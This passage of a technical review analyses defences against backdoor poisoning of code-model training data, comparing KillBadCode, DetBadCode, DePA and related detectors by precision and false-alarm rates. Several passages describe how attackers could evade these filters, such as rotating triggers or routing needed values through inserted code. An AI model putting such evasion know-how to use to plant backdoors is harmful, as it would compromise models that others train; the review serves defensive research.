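The paper doesn't report the 6% precision, which is calculated from its recall and false positive rate. The printed precision of 85.12% can't describe a dataset with 1% poison, because it would allow only about 38 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.18%. Most of the printed precisions fit a half-poisoned dataset, but 85.12% equals 100% minus the paper's false positive rate, so that figure may be a simple mistake.

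If r is the share of poisoned samples, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = rR / (rR + (1 − r)F)

With 100% recall, most flagged samples are poisoned only if the false positive rate F is below r / (1 − r), which is roughly the poisoning rate r when poison is rare. The table applies the formula to four false positive rates, also assuming 100% recall. The 2.04% rate is DetBadCode's best result on defect detection, and the other three are KillBadCode's.

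| False positive rate | Precision at 50% poisoning | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.43% | 81% | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 14.88% | 87% | 43% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 2.04% | 98% | 84% | 33% | 5% |
| 1.11% | 99% | 91% | 48% | 8% |

KillBadCode's lowest false-alarm rate in the main tests is 1.11%, apart from the doubtful 0.53% for code repair. Even at 1.11%, slightly more than half of the samples it discards would be clean if 1% of the data were poisoned.

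*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) reports false alarms as raw counts, which makes it easier to see how much clean code is flagged. Its method, CodeTracer, traces a bad code completion back to the training examples behind it. In one set of eight attacks, it wrongly flagged between 28 and 69 of 80,000 clean examples, less than 0.1%. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1.11% would flag 888 of them. CodeTracer has an easier task because it starts from a completion already known to be bad, but its counts give an idea of how low the rate has to be when poison is very rare.

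### Ordinary code that looks out of place

A high deletion score means only that a token fits poorly with the code around it, which happens in legitimate code for many reasons. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of code | Example | Why a language model may find it surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Rare domain names | `haversine_km` in a mapping library | The seed set may contain no geography |
| Abbreviations | `rb` for a ring buffer | Short and opaque, much like an attacker's suffix |
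| Constants | A long hexadecimal number in a hash function | The exact value may appear nowhere else |
| Generated code | `_t17 = _t16 + 4;` | Its naming scheme differs from that of human programmers |
| Debugging leftovers | `print("got here 2")` | The message has little to do with the function |
| Real dead code | A branch behind an option that nobody can switch on any more | It may use names from an older version of the program |

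Adding up scores over the whole dataset prevents false alarms on odd tokens that are rare, such as the hexadecimal constant, but not on an abbreviation that a large project uses in hundreds of functions.

Generated code is probably the hardest case. A code generator can put the same odd token into thousands of functions, just as an attacker does with a fixed trigger. KillBadCode can't distinguish the two because it measures only how surprising a token is and how often it occurs.

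Many of the suspicious tokens are ordinary words. Sun and colleagues compare average token scores to defend their n-gram model, and the ten highest-scoring tokens include `Float`, `Time`, `Int`, `Buffer`, `name` and `write`. The tokens with the largest total scores may be different, but these averages show that a common word can score highly when it follows tokens that rarely precede it in the seed set.

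### Natural and planted dead code

A detector that looks for planted dead code could also flag dead code that programmers left in themselves. Sun and colleagues therefore compared 20 clean snippets containing dead code with 20 poisoned ones, measuring each snippet's perplexity with and without the dead code. On average, the programmers' own dead code lowered perplexity by 0.267, making the function slightly easier to predict, while the attacker's raised it by 0.150.

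Their explanation is that programmers write dead code to suit its context. This is plausible, since an abandoned branch usually mentions the function's own variables, while `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");` is unrelated to the code around it.

But the test is too small to support a firm conclusion. Sun and colleagues call the difference significant without giving a statistical test or the spread of the individual values. If the changes in each group had a standard deviation of 1, the gap of 0.417 would be only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap would be convincing, but a cut-off halfway between the averages would still misclassify about a quarter of the snippets in each group if the values followed a bell curve.

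There is also a problem with the example of natural dead code. It is a Python function that calculates a discount and contains these lines:

`if discount_type == "none":`
`    print("No discount applied")`

Sun and colleagues describe the message as unreachable, but the function as printed displays it whenever someone passes a valid price and `"none"` as the discount type. If other examples were also live code, the experiment partly compared ordinary statements with planted ones, which is an easier test. A more informative experiment would use hundreds of branches that a compiler or a developer had confirmed as dead, and would publish the result for each.

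KillBadCode doesn't apply this comparison. It deletes single tokens rather than whole statements, and a token from a planted statement can cause it to discard a clean function whether or not that function contains dead code.

### Why renaming and generated statements cause the most alarms

The highest false positive rates came from CodePoisoner's replaced names and BNC's grammar-generated statements. The triggers must be the main cause, because all five tests on a task use nearly the same clean samples and KillBadCode always lists ten tokens. When the trigger is BadCode's fixed `rb`, the list contains nine other tokens, and the ten together flag 3.81% of the clean Devign functions.

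Those nine harmless tokens should be much the same in the other tests, so they can't account for more than about 3.81% there either. The remaining 11 points for BNC's generated statements, and nearly 20 for CodePoisoner, must come from parts of the triggers that also occur in clean code.

A subword tokeniser may split CodePoisoner's trigger `testo_init` into pieces such as `test`, `o` and `init`. Many legitimate C functions have `init` in their names, and KillBadCode discards them all if `init` gets onto its list of suspected trigger tokens. The suffix `rb` is much rarer, so the same rule discards fewer legitimate functions.

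Grammar-generated statements cause a similar problem because their wording varies. One sample may contain `exp` and another `sin`, with different numbers and messages. To catch every variant, the list must include either a token they all share, which is likely to be common in legitimate code, or several of the tokens that vary, each of which also has legitimate uses. A single distinctive token is enough to catch BNC's fixed statement.

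A shorter list would be a poor remedy because some of the tokens that cause false alarms also help catch the poison. Detectors that classify a whole sample by its perplexity face a similar trade-off. *DRAINCODE* (2026), which studies poisoned code in the collections that code generators search for examples, found that the false positive rate rose sharply as such a detector caught more of the poison. To cut false alarms without losing recall, a detector needs information besides perplexity, and DetBadCode uses the samples' labels and the structure of the code.

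### Filtering tokens by label

In a classification dataset, an attacker links the trigger to one label. If the target is "non-defective" (label 0), the poisoned samples all have that label, so the trigger appears under label 0 far more often than under label 1. A rare domain-specific name usually isn't associated with either label.

DetBadCode measures this imbalance for the ten tokens on KillBadCode's list. Its first measure is the normalised frequency ratio:

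NFR(t) = log( P(t | 0) / P(t | 1) )

Here P(t | 0) and P(t | 1) are the token's relative frequencies in code with labels 0 and 1. A token equally common under both labels gets a score of 0.

The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

D(P ∥ Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

The sum over all tokens gives one number for the whole vocabulary. DetBadCode presumably judges a single token by its term in the sum. That term takes frequency into account, so a token that occurs three times under one label and never under the other doesn't automatically look important.

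DetBadCode then keeps only tokens with a Z-score of at least 3, meaning at least three standard deviations above the average. Yuan and colleagues don't explain exactly how they combine the two measures before this test.

Suppose the trigger is `rb`, as in `get_credential_rb`, both labels have the same amount of code, and clean functions use `rb` 20 times under each. The attacker adds 219 uses under label 0. The ratio is then 239 to 20, or about 12, and its natural logarithm is about 2.5. If NFR has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 across tokens, `rb` has a Z-score of about 4.1 and stays on the list. A harmless token with 12 uses under one label and 10 under the other has a Z-score of 0.3. DetBadCode drops that token, and so keeps every clean function that KillBadCode would have discarded for that token alone.

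If the attacker rotated among five such tokens, each would gain only about 44 uses. The ratio would be 64 to 20, giving a Z-score of 1.9, and the filter would drop all five triggers. Recall stayed at 100% in the tests with BadCode's mixed triggers, so those tokens must have had higher Z-scores. But the threshold could still exclude triggers with weaker associations. When Yuan and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 5, false alarms kept falling as the threshold rose, but above 3 the filter removed real triggers and recall dropped significantly.

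Some legitimate tokens also favour one label, and a defect detector should learn from them. For instance, `strcpy` may be more common in defective functions. If the Z-score keeps its sign, `strcpy` has a negative score and drops off the list, as the defender wants, but a trigger for the "defective" label would drop off too. Using the absolute value would catch that trigger but might also keep `strcpy` on the list. The attacks on defect and clone detection all targeted label 0, so the tests don't cover triggers for the other label.

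### Checking whether a token can go

The second filter looks at each function that contains a surviving token. It uses the function's syntax tree, a representation of how its parts fit together, and checks three conditions:

1. Removing the token must preserve the intended meaning.
2. The remaining code must still be valid syntax.
3. If the token belongs to a larger structure, such as a statement, removing the whole structure must not stop the code from compiling.

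DetBadCode treats a suspicious token as removable only if it meets all three conditions. It considers a function clean only if none of the function's suspicious tokens is removable.

Removing the suffix from `get_credential_rb` leaves `get_credential`. To check whether this changes the meaning, DetBadCode converts both names into vectors with CodeBERT and measures their cosine similarity. A high value suggests that `rb` added nothing to the meaning. The shorter name is also valid, and the program still compiles if every use of the name changes with it. The token is therefore removable, so DetBadCode discards the function.

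In a clean C function, `rb` might be a ring buffer, as in `rb->head`. Removing `rb` leaves `->head`, which is invalid, so DetBadCode keeps the function. It should also keep a function that calls `fopen(path, "rb")`, because there `rb` isn't part of an identifier and removing it would change how the program opens the file.

An honest programmer's `init_rb` would probably fare worse. Removing the suffix leaves `init`, a good name with a similar meaning, so the original name looks much like the attacker's version. The similarity could also be high when the suffix matters. The `_le` in `read_u32_le` means that the function reads a number in little-endian byte order, and `read_u32` loses that information.

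It is less clear how this check handles dead code. In `if (exp(0.94) >= 11)`, for example, the surviving token might be `exp`. It is the entire name of a function, so by the reasoning used for `rb->head` it can't be removed, and the poisoned sample should escape detection. Yet recall for these statements stayed at 100%. DetBadCode may instead test whether the whole statement can be removed, as the third condition suggests. But a program often still compiles without an ordinary statement such as `count++;`, so checking compilation would do little to prevent false alarms on clean code. The check on meaning would have to prevent them, and Yuan and colleagues describe that check only for names.

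The text and pseudocode also differ on what the filter examines. In the text, the filter decides separately for each function, which would keep the ring-buffer code. In the pseudocode, it decides once per token and discards every sample that contains a removable token, which would include the ring-buffer code.

### Gains and ablation

Yuan and colleagues tested the filters on the three attacks that they regarded as prone to false alarms. Recall was 100% in all twelve tests. Each cell gives the false positive rate of KillBadCode, then that of DetBadCode:

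| Task | BadCode (Mixed) | BNC (Grammar) | CodePoisoner (Variable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 5.18% → 2.31% | 14.88% → 2.04% | 23.43% → 14.41% |
| Clone detection | 11.98% → 3.27% | 12.39% → 4.52% | 15.58% → 11.34% |
| Code search | 1.38% → 1.38% | 4.69% → 3.99% | 20.31% → 14.02% |
| Code repair | 1.44% → 1.44% | 2.67% → 2.02% | 3.77% → 2.46% |

Across the twelve tests, the average false positive rate fell from 9.8% to 5.3%. Running time rose modestly, for example from 20 to 25 minutes on defect detection.

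DetBadCode does best against BNC's generated statements on defect detection. Its false positive rate there is 2.04%, so it discards about 440 clean Devign functions instead of 3,220. At 1% poisoning, precision rises from about 6% to 33%, and a reviewer could realistically read the 660 flagged functions.

Against CodePoisoner, DetBadCode still has a false positive rate of 14.41%. It discards about 3,120 clean functions, and its precision is under 7%. This is surprising, because the label filter should have dropped any token that common. If one token occurred in 3,120 clean functions, split evenly between the labels, adding 219 poisoned functions would raise the ratio between the labels only to about 1.14. Perhaps several surviving tokens already appeared more often under one label in clean code. The divergence measure may also have kept common tokens, since it gives them more weight.

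To find out how much each filter contributed, Yuan and colleagues switched them off in turn. The table gives the false positive rates for two of the attacks:

| Filters in use | Defect detection: BNC (Grammar) | Defect detection: CodePoisoner | Clone detection: BNC (Grammar) | Clone detection: CodePoisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.88% | 23.43% | 12.39% | 15.58% |
| Program analysis only | 12.31% | 21.79% | 11.07% | 14.53% |
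| Labels only | 7.77% | 17.79% | 5.82% | 12.34% |
| Both | 2.04% | 14.41% | 4.52% | 11.34% |

The label filter has a larger effect than program analysis. Program analysis alone made no difference for BadCode on either task, although Yuan and colleagues explain that analysis with the example `get_credential_rb`.

Program analysis is more useful after the label filter has run. With BNC's statements on defect detection, it cut false alarms by 17% on its own, but by 74% once the label filter had shortened the list. This fits the rule for keeping a function, under which one removable suspicious token is enough to reject it. If a clean function contains four suspicious tokens and the label filter drops three, the function is more likely to be kept.

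The published figures contain several small inconsistencies. In the text, BadCode's fixed trigger goes from 3.81% to 2.31%, but in the results table 2.31% belongs to the mixed trigger, which starts at 5.18%. The ablation table labels the attack "fixed" but shows it going from 5.18% to 2.13%. The printed average before filtering on defect detection, 14.04%, is correct only if BadCode started at 3.81%. The discussion of the ablation also attributes reductions of 17.27% and 7.00% to the label filter, but the table lists them under program analysis. These inconsistencies don't change the main results for BNC or CodePoisoner.

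### Data without labels and attackers who know the rules

The label filter needs a labeled dataset, and its formula assumes two labels. Defect detection and clone detection fit these requirements well. A code generation dataset pairs each request with a program, and nearly every program is different, so there are no groups in which to compare a token's frequency. A defender could group programs by some feature of the output, such as whether they call a shell command, but choosing a useful one would require a good guess about the attacker's aim.

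This problem may already show in the results for code search and code repair, which have no simple class labels. The false positive rate for BadCode's mixed triggers didn't change on either task. Yuan and colleagues don't explain what replaced the labels for these tasks, so it isn't clear which filter produced the gains against the other two attacks.

Program analysis works without labels, but it depends on hand-written rules. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect rules could let poisoned samples through, and that an attacker who knows the rules could design a trigger to evade them.

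Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train in Vain*, show that inserted code can be made to look useful to an automatic checker. Their method, FunPoison, lets dataset owners discourage unauthorised training by adding short fragments to the code. Unlike dead code, these fragments run. Each one uses its own variables in a harmless way, such as checking a size, so that static analysis doesn't remove it as unused. Xiao and colleagues report that all the altered programs still compiled and worked correctly.

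DetBadCode might still find such a fragment removable, because the program works without it. But a backdoor attacker could pass a value that the program needs through the inserted variable. Removing the fragment would then break the program, so DetBadCode's rules would count the function as clean.

### Which clean code disappears

Losing clean data may not matter much, because Sun and colleagues found that the trained models performed about as well even in the tests where KillBadCode discarded the most. With CodePoisoner on defect detection, it removed 23.43% of the clean functions, and accuracy fell from 62.79% to 61.96%. On code search, it removed 20.31% of the clean samples, and the model's score rose from 79.66 to 79.93.

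These results are good for the average case, but they can't rule out damage to particular kinds of code. With 2,732 test functions, an accuracy of about 62% has a standard error of 0.9 points, so a small overall loss, or a large loss limited to rare code, would be hard to see. If 3% of the test functions came from one specialised field and the model's accuracy on them fell by 20 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points.

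The losses are unlikely to be random, because KillBadCode discards every sample that contains a listed token. Listing `init` could remove every initialisation function from the training data, and listing a project's own abbreviation could remove most of that project. The label filter may also skew the class balance, because it is designed to keep tokens that favour one label.

A detector that removes surprising code could discard many of the most useful examples for training a defect detection model. Buggy code tends to be less natural than other code, and Yuan and colleagues note that complex logic can also make code less natural. Neither paper breaks down the discarded samples by label, project or kind of code, although the experiments must have produced this information.

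Both papers suggest that the defender can recover some of the discarded samples by training a model on the cleaned dataset and using it to predict their labels. If the prediction matches a sample's original label, the sample goes back into the dataset. Sun and colleagues say that this reduced false alarms on all four tasks but took extra time. They give no figures in the paper.

How well this remedy works should depend on how good the model is. After KillBadCode removed BNC's generated statements from the defect-detection data, the new model was 63.12% accurate and still labelled 22.48% of triggered inputs "non-defective". If the discarded functions behave like the test functions, the remedy would restore about 2,030 of the 3,220 clean ones and about 49 of the 219 poisoned ones. It suits clone detection better, because clone-detection models make far fewer mistakes.

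## DePA: comparing the perplexity of whole lines

Deleting single tokens works badly on dead code because its tokens make one another predictable. DePA (Dead Code Perplexity Analysis) instead deletes one line at a time. Tsai and colleagues designed it for datasets used to train code generators. It needs no clean seed set because it uses an off-the-shelf model, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, to measure how natural the remaining code is.

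A line is a natural unit for dead code because a planted statement usually fills one or two complete lines. For example, if an attacker adds `if random() < 0: print("fail")` to a Python function, deleting that line removes all the perplexity the statement added and restores the original function.

Whole lines match the trigger less well when the planted statement has a body on a separate line. If the attacker plants `while random() >= 68:` with an indented `print` below it, deleting the first line leaves a wrongly indented `print`, and deleting the second leaves a loop without a body. Each deletion removes some of the surprise but adds a syntax error. ONION has the same problem, but it is milder here because the trigger is split into two pieces instead of 14.

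### The score for a line

Suppose a program has n lines, and let xⱼ be the perplexity of the program without line j. DePA scores line i by averaging the perplexities of all the shortened programs that still contain it:

PPL-Line(i) = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ xⱼ, for every j except i

This looks like a measure of how the line behaves in many contexts, but it is simpler than that. If S is the sum of all n perplexities, then

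PPL-Line(i) = (S − xᵢ) / (n − 1)

S and n are the same for every line, so the score is a constant minus xᵢ/(n − 1). ONION's deletion score is the original perplexity minus xᵢ, so the two scores rank the lines in the same order. DePA is therefore ONION's deletion test applied to lines, with a different threshold.

DePA sets that threshold separately for each program. It flags a line whose score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the program's line scores. It classifies the program as poisoned if it flags at least one line.

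Suppose a program has six lines, and deleting each in turn gives perplexities of 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.0, 3.6 and 5.1. Their sum is 29, so the fifth line scores (29 − 3.6)/5 = 5.08, and the others score between 4.76 and 4.80. The mean score is 4.83 and the standard deviation is 0.11, which puts the cut-off at 5.00. The fifth line is about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so DePA flags it. The pseudocode squares the line scores before comparing them, but that makes almost no difference here.

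Setting the threshold within each program solves one of ONION's problems. A foreign line changes perplexity less in a long program than in a short one, but the effects of the other lines shrink too, so the lines can still be compared with each other.

A drawback is that DePA discards the size of the effect. If the six perplexities were 5.000, 5.001, 5.002, 5.000, 4.986 and 5.001, the fifth line's deletion score would again lie 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, although deleting the line hardly changes the perplexity. DePA also doesn't use the perplexity of the complete program. If that perplexity were 3.4 in the first example, every line, including the fifth, would make the program more natural. ONION would give the fifth line a negative score, but DePA would still flag it because it lowers the perplexity least. It would be easy to require a positive deletion score as well.

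### Locating the planted line

Tsai and colleagues tested DePA on four datasets of Python programs paired with written tasks. MBPP and HumanEval contain short programming exercises, MathQA-Python contains mathematical word problems, and APPS contains longer programming problems. The researchers poisoned 5% of each dataset with four dead-code triggers: fixed and grammar-generated versions of BNC's statements and of Wan and colleagues' logging code.

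The DePA paper compares its method with four versions of ONION, which use either CodeGPT or CodeLlama to measure perplexity and either the model's own tokeniser or one that follows Python's rules. DePA averaged 0.85 for locating the dead code, while the ONION versions scored 0.20 to 0.41. The abstract calls this measure precision, so it is probably the share of flagged code that was planted.

| Dataset | DePA | ONION with CodeGPT, Python tokens | ONION with CodeLlama, Python tokens |
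|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| HumanEval | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| MathQA-Python | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| APPS | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

These are averages over the four triggers. All three detectors do worst on APPS, perhaps because a longer program has more legitimate code that can look odd.

The choice of unit seems to matter a great deal. With CodeLlama as the scoring model throughout, the average over all the tests rises from 0.20 for the model's own tokens to 0.31 for Python tokens and 0.85 for lines. The threshold also changes between Python tokens and lines, so the unit may not explain all of that increase.

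Location is worth measuring separately because a detector can discard the right samples for the wrong reason. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) warns that recall over samples does not show whether a defence has identified the attack's mechanism. In this kind of dataset, knowing the location also lets the defender delete the planted line and keep the program if the rest of it correctly solves the task, because there is no false label.

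Tsai and colleagues ran the Python checkers Vulture and Pylint on the four triggers, and neither marked any of them as dead or unreachable. These tools look for problems such as unused variables and functions, while the planted code is dead because its condition is never true when the program runs. CodeLlama doesn't prove that the condition is impossible either, but detection only requires it to assign the line a low probability.

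### Why most flagged programs are clean

In tests on MBPP and HumanEval, DePA had an average F1 score of 0.28 for finding poisoned programs. The four versions of ONION averaged between 0.09 and 0.14, and most of them did no better than flagging every program.

Even if DePA had caught every poisoned program, an F1 score of 0.28 would mean that its precision was only 16% and that it flagged about five clean programs for every poisoned one.

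Tsai and colleagues also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen poisoned program above a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. It ranges from 0.5 for random ranking to 1 for perfect ranking. DePA reached 0.80, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for ONION.

An AUROC of 0.80 is compatible with an F1 score of 0.28 when few programs are poisoned. Among 1,000 programs with 50 poisoned ones, this AUROC means that a poisoned program ranks, on average, below a fifth of the 950 clean programs. That fifth is 190 programs, nearly four times the number of poisoned ones.

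The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of lines, because a single line above the cut-off is enough to cause one. If line scores were independent and normally distributed, about 6.7% of lines would score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of at least one such line would then be 43% in a clean program of eight lines and 85% in one of 27 lines.

Tsai and colleagues settled on 1.5 after comparing thresholds. The same calculation shows what they were trading off:

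| Standard deviations above the mean | Clean 8-line programs flagged | Clean 27-line programs flagged | Shortest program that DePA can flag | Upper limit on the share of lines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75% | 99% | 3 lines | 50% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 85% | 4 lines | 31% |
| 2.0 | 17% | 46% | 6 lines | 20% |

The last two columns don't depend on the bell curve. In a program with n lines, no line can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. At a threshold of 1.5, DePA can never flag a program of three lines, however strange one of them is. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms on long programs but leave more short programs unprotected.

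Real line scores don't follow the bell curve closely, and the actual false positive rate on MBPP must be lower than 43%. In the easiest test on MBPP, with 20 insertions per poisoned program, DePA's F1 score was 0.41, which is possible only if it flagged at most about 15% of the clean programs. One reason may be that clean programs often contain a line whose removal badly damages the code, such as the function's opening line. Such a line increases the standard deviation, which makes it harder for any other line to pass the cut-off.

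This limit also implies a maximum recall. The clean programs should be nearly the same in every MBPP test, so if the threshold was also nearly the same, the false positive rate can't have changed much. The four main triggers had F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.29 on MBPP. With a false positive rate of at most 15%, DePA can't have caught more than about two thirds of those poisoned programs. The figure of 0.94 for locating dead code in MBPP must therefore either leave out the programs that DePA missed or count the highest-scoring line even where it fell below the threshold.

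### Several planted statements in one program

Tsai and colleagues also inserted between 1 and 20 random pieces of dead code into each poisoned MBPP program:

| Insertions | DePA's F1 score for finding poisoned programs | DePA's accuracy in locating dead code | Accuracy of ONION with CodeLlama, Python tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
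| 10 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

ONION overtakes DePA at ten insertions, but that is hardly a success, because random guessing also becomes more accurate as insertions increase. In an eight-line program with one insertion of one or two lines, a line chosen at random would be dead code about 16% of the time. With 20 such insertions, totaling 30 lines, it would be dead code 79% of the time. DePA is far better than chance against one planted statement but only a little better against 20.

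Repeated insertion also weakens the comparison between lines. Once most of a program is dead code, the planted lines largely determine the mean perplexity and no longer stand out from it. DePA can flag at most 31% of the lines in any program, so in this example it could flag no more than 11 of the 38, and at least 19 of the 30 planted lines would remain after cleaning. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would be unwise to turn an eight-line program into one of 38 lines, but three insertions already lower the accuracy from 0.95 to 0.71.

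### How CodeLlama can succeed here and fail in KillBadCode

When Sun and colleagues used CodeLlama to evaluate single tokens in KillBadCode, they discarded 92.87% of the clean functions. The two experiments use the same family of models but differ in almost everything else.

A whole line unrelated to the program is harder for CodeLlama to predict than a suffix that recurs throughout a function. DePA's pseudocode passes the written task to the model along with the code, which should make an irrelevant line even harder to predict.

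DePA also doesn't pool scores over the dataset as KillBadCode does, so a line affects only the verdict on its own program. The test data differed too, since KillBadCode was tested on C functions with `rb` added to names and DePA on Python programs with planted dead code.

CodeLlama's success in DePA is also mostly in locating dead code. DePA classifies whole programs poorly, so there is less of a contradiction to explain. Running DePA on the same programs with a 4-gram model would show how much it gains from using a large model.

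Detection with CodeLlama may work better on the public datasets than it would on a company's private code. MBPP and HumanEval came out in 2021, two years before CodeLlama, so the model may have seen their solutions during training. If it did, clean lines would be unusually predictable, and an added line would stand out more.

### The cost of deleting lines

Deleting lines takes far fewer passes through the model than deleting tokens. With CodeLlama as the judge in both cases, DePA processed between 13 and 55 times as many programs per minute as ONION, depending on the dataset. ONION can make up some of the difference by using the smaller CodeGPT:

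| Dataset | DePA, programs per minute | ONION with CodeGPT | ONION with CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 149 | 120 | 9.1 |
| HumanEval | 129 | 46 | 2.4 |
| MathQA-Python | 68 | 36 | 2.9 |
| APPS | 5.5 | 14 | 0.4 |

On APPS, DePA was the slower of the two methods. A program with twice as many lines needs twice as many passes, and each pass covers about twice as much code, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the program's length.

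Tsai and colleagues also list total processing times, such as DePA's 22 seconds for MBPP and 80 minutes for APPS. These seem to cover only the poisoned 5% of each dataset. ONION with CodeLlama took 316 seconds on MBPP, and at 9.1 programs per minute that is enough time for 48 of the 974 programs, or about 5%. A real defender doesn't know which programs are poisoned and has to check them all. If the same is true for APPS, that would take DePA about 27 hours.

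### Scoring a line without deleting it

A later method scores each line independently of the scores in the rest of its program. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to keep private data out of a model's training, but they also tested their method on planted dead code. They flag a line if the average surprise of its tokens, given everything before it, exceeds a fixed threshold. This takes one pass per program instead of one per line.

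DePA's original poisoned files were unavailable, so Tyagi and colleagues rebuilt them from the published procedure. They scored lines with the same model as DePA, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, and chose the threshold on MBPP, where they knew which lines were planted. They then applied that threshold, 3.58 nats per token (a perplexity of 36), unchanged to HumanEval.

The AUROC for lines was 0.99. The average F1 score on HumanEval was 0.639, which Tyagi and colleagues compared with DePA's published average of 0.240. But the two scores measure different things, because theirs counts lines and DePA's counts programs.

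A rough comparison is still possible. For three of the four triggers, the new method found every planted line, with a precision of 57%. Each HumanEval test had 8 poisoned and 156 clean programs, and the four tests contained 48 planted lines in total. Since every test had at least 8 planted lines, none could have had more than 24, which at 57% precision means at most 18 false alarms. Even if each false alarm fell in a different clean program, the F1 score for programs would be 0.47. DePA scored 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19 on the same three triggers.

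So the simpler method probably works better on these triggers, most likely because its threshold is fixed. It flags nothing in a clean program whose lines are all fairly predictable, whereas DePA might flag the oddest line. Averaging per token also removes an advantage that long lines have in a deletion test, where deleting 30 slightly surprising tokens can lower a program's perplexity more than deleting 12 very surprising ones.

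A deletion test should have one advantage over the direct score, because it also measures how much a line helps predict other lines. A line that introduces an unusual variable may be surprising in itself, but it makes the later lines that use the variable easier to predict. Dead code rarely makes other lines easier to predict, so combining the two measures might work better than using either alone.

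The size of the improvement is uncertain. Tyagi and colleagues tuned the threshold with labelled examples of the same general kind of poison, which a defender wouldn't normally have. Each test also included only eight poisoned programs. On the fourth trigger, one of the two grammar-generated ones, precision and recall were both only 37.5%. Tyagi and colleagues describe the planted code as conspicuous, and say the test doesn't show whether their method would find subtle insecure code that fits its context.

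### Whole statements and names

Another way to improve on comparing whole lines is to follow the structure of the code. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a complete `if` or `for` statement as one unit, because planted dead code can extend over several lines. This would avoid leaving a loop without its body. *CodePurify* also tests each identifier separately, replacing it everywhere it occurs.

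CodePurify protects a model that may already contain a backdoor. It scores each statement or identifier by how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes when that part is masked, rather than by perplexity. In one example, masking the planted statement changed the confidence by 0.68 and reversed the answer, while masking any other statement had very little effect. In the clean version of the function, masking almost any statement had a noticeable effect.

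Mu and colleagues use this difference to decide whether a program is poisoned at all, a step DePA handles badly. They scale the changes in confidence to add up to 1 and compute their entropy. The program counts as poisoned if the entropy is low, meaning that one element accounts for most of the change, and as clean if the changes are spread out.

Mu and colleagues can't have run exactly the formula they published. It raises e to the power of each change in confidence before computing the shares, and no change can exceed 1. With only two elements, one changing the confidence by 1 and the other by 0, the entropy would be 0.58, and more elements would raise it further. Almost no program could fall below their recommended threshold of 0.1, so they presumably scaled the changes some other way in their experiments. They report that CodePurify reduced average attack success rates by 40%, 40% and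 12% on three tasks, compared with the best existing defences.

DePA can't test identifiers separately. When the trigger is the suffix in `get_credential_rb`, DePA can delete only the whole line `def get_credential_rb(self):`. This removes the function's opening line, so perplexity may well rise, in which case the poisoned line will look like one of the most useful in the program. Any other lines that use the name still contain the trigger. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that DePA has difficulty with changed variable and function names.

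Formatting causes similar problems. Tsai and colleagues note that C++ allows several statements on one line, so a planted statement can share a line with legitimate code. Long Python statements often continue over several lines, and a fragment of one can look odd by itself. Running an automatic formatter over the dataset would remove some of this variation, but it wouldn't separate a trigger from the rest of a name.

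## Triggers that look like ordinary code

Perplexity detectors flag surprising code, so an attacker may try to use a trigger that looks ordinary. Sun and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack. If a large share of clean samples also contain the trigger, the model trains on it paired with many different correct outputs, and the few poisoned samples barely change what it learns. Even if the model did learn the trigger, ordinary inputs would keep activating the backdoor until someone noticed.

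There is decent evidence that a trigger has to be rare in clean code to work. But rare code doesn't always contain surprising tokens, so a language model that looks for them may miss some triggers.

### `get` against `rb`

Sun and colleagues compared BadCode's trigger `rb` with `get` in code search. `get` occurs in 61.48% of the Python snippets in CodeSearchNet, and a poisoned function named `get_credentials` looks normal.

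The code with `get` had a perplexity of 2.49, compared with 3.34 for the code with `rb`, but the attack with `get` failed. It left the attacker's snippets at an average normalized rank of 52.14, while `rb` moved them up to 4.71 (a lower number means a stronger attack). A model trained on clean data ranked snippets with BadCode's trigger higher than the `get` attack did, at 46.27. Sun and colleagues add that the earlier BadCode study also found frequent tokens to be weaker triggers.

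These two tokens are near the extremes, so the comparison doesn't show how rare a trigger has to be. A rough calculation helps. If r is the share of poisoned samples and f is the share of clean samples that contain the trigger, then

share of trigger-bearing samples that are poisoned = r / (r + (1 − r)f)

With 1% of the data poisoned, this gives:

| Clean samples that contain the trigger | Trigger-bearing samples that are poisoned | Clean inputs per 100,000 that could activate the backdoor |
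|---|---|---|
| 61.48% | 1.6% | 61,480 |
| 10% | 9% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 10 |

A trigger found in one clean snippet out of 1,000 already has a strong link to the attacker's output, and making it ten times rarer strengthens the link only slightly. The trigger may not even need to be that rare, because clean samples that contain it don't weaken the link if they happen to have the attacker's label. So the trigger has to be uncommon, but it can be code that honest programmers sometimes write.

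The formula also gives the precision of a plain text search for the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can therefore search for it with high precision if it is strongly linked to the target.

### Rare code without surprising tokens

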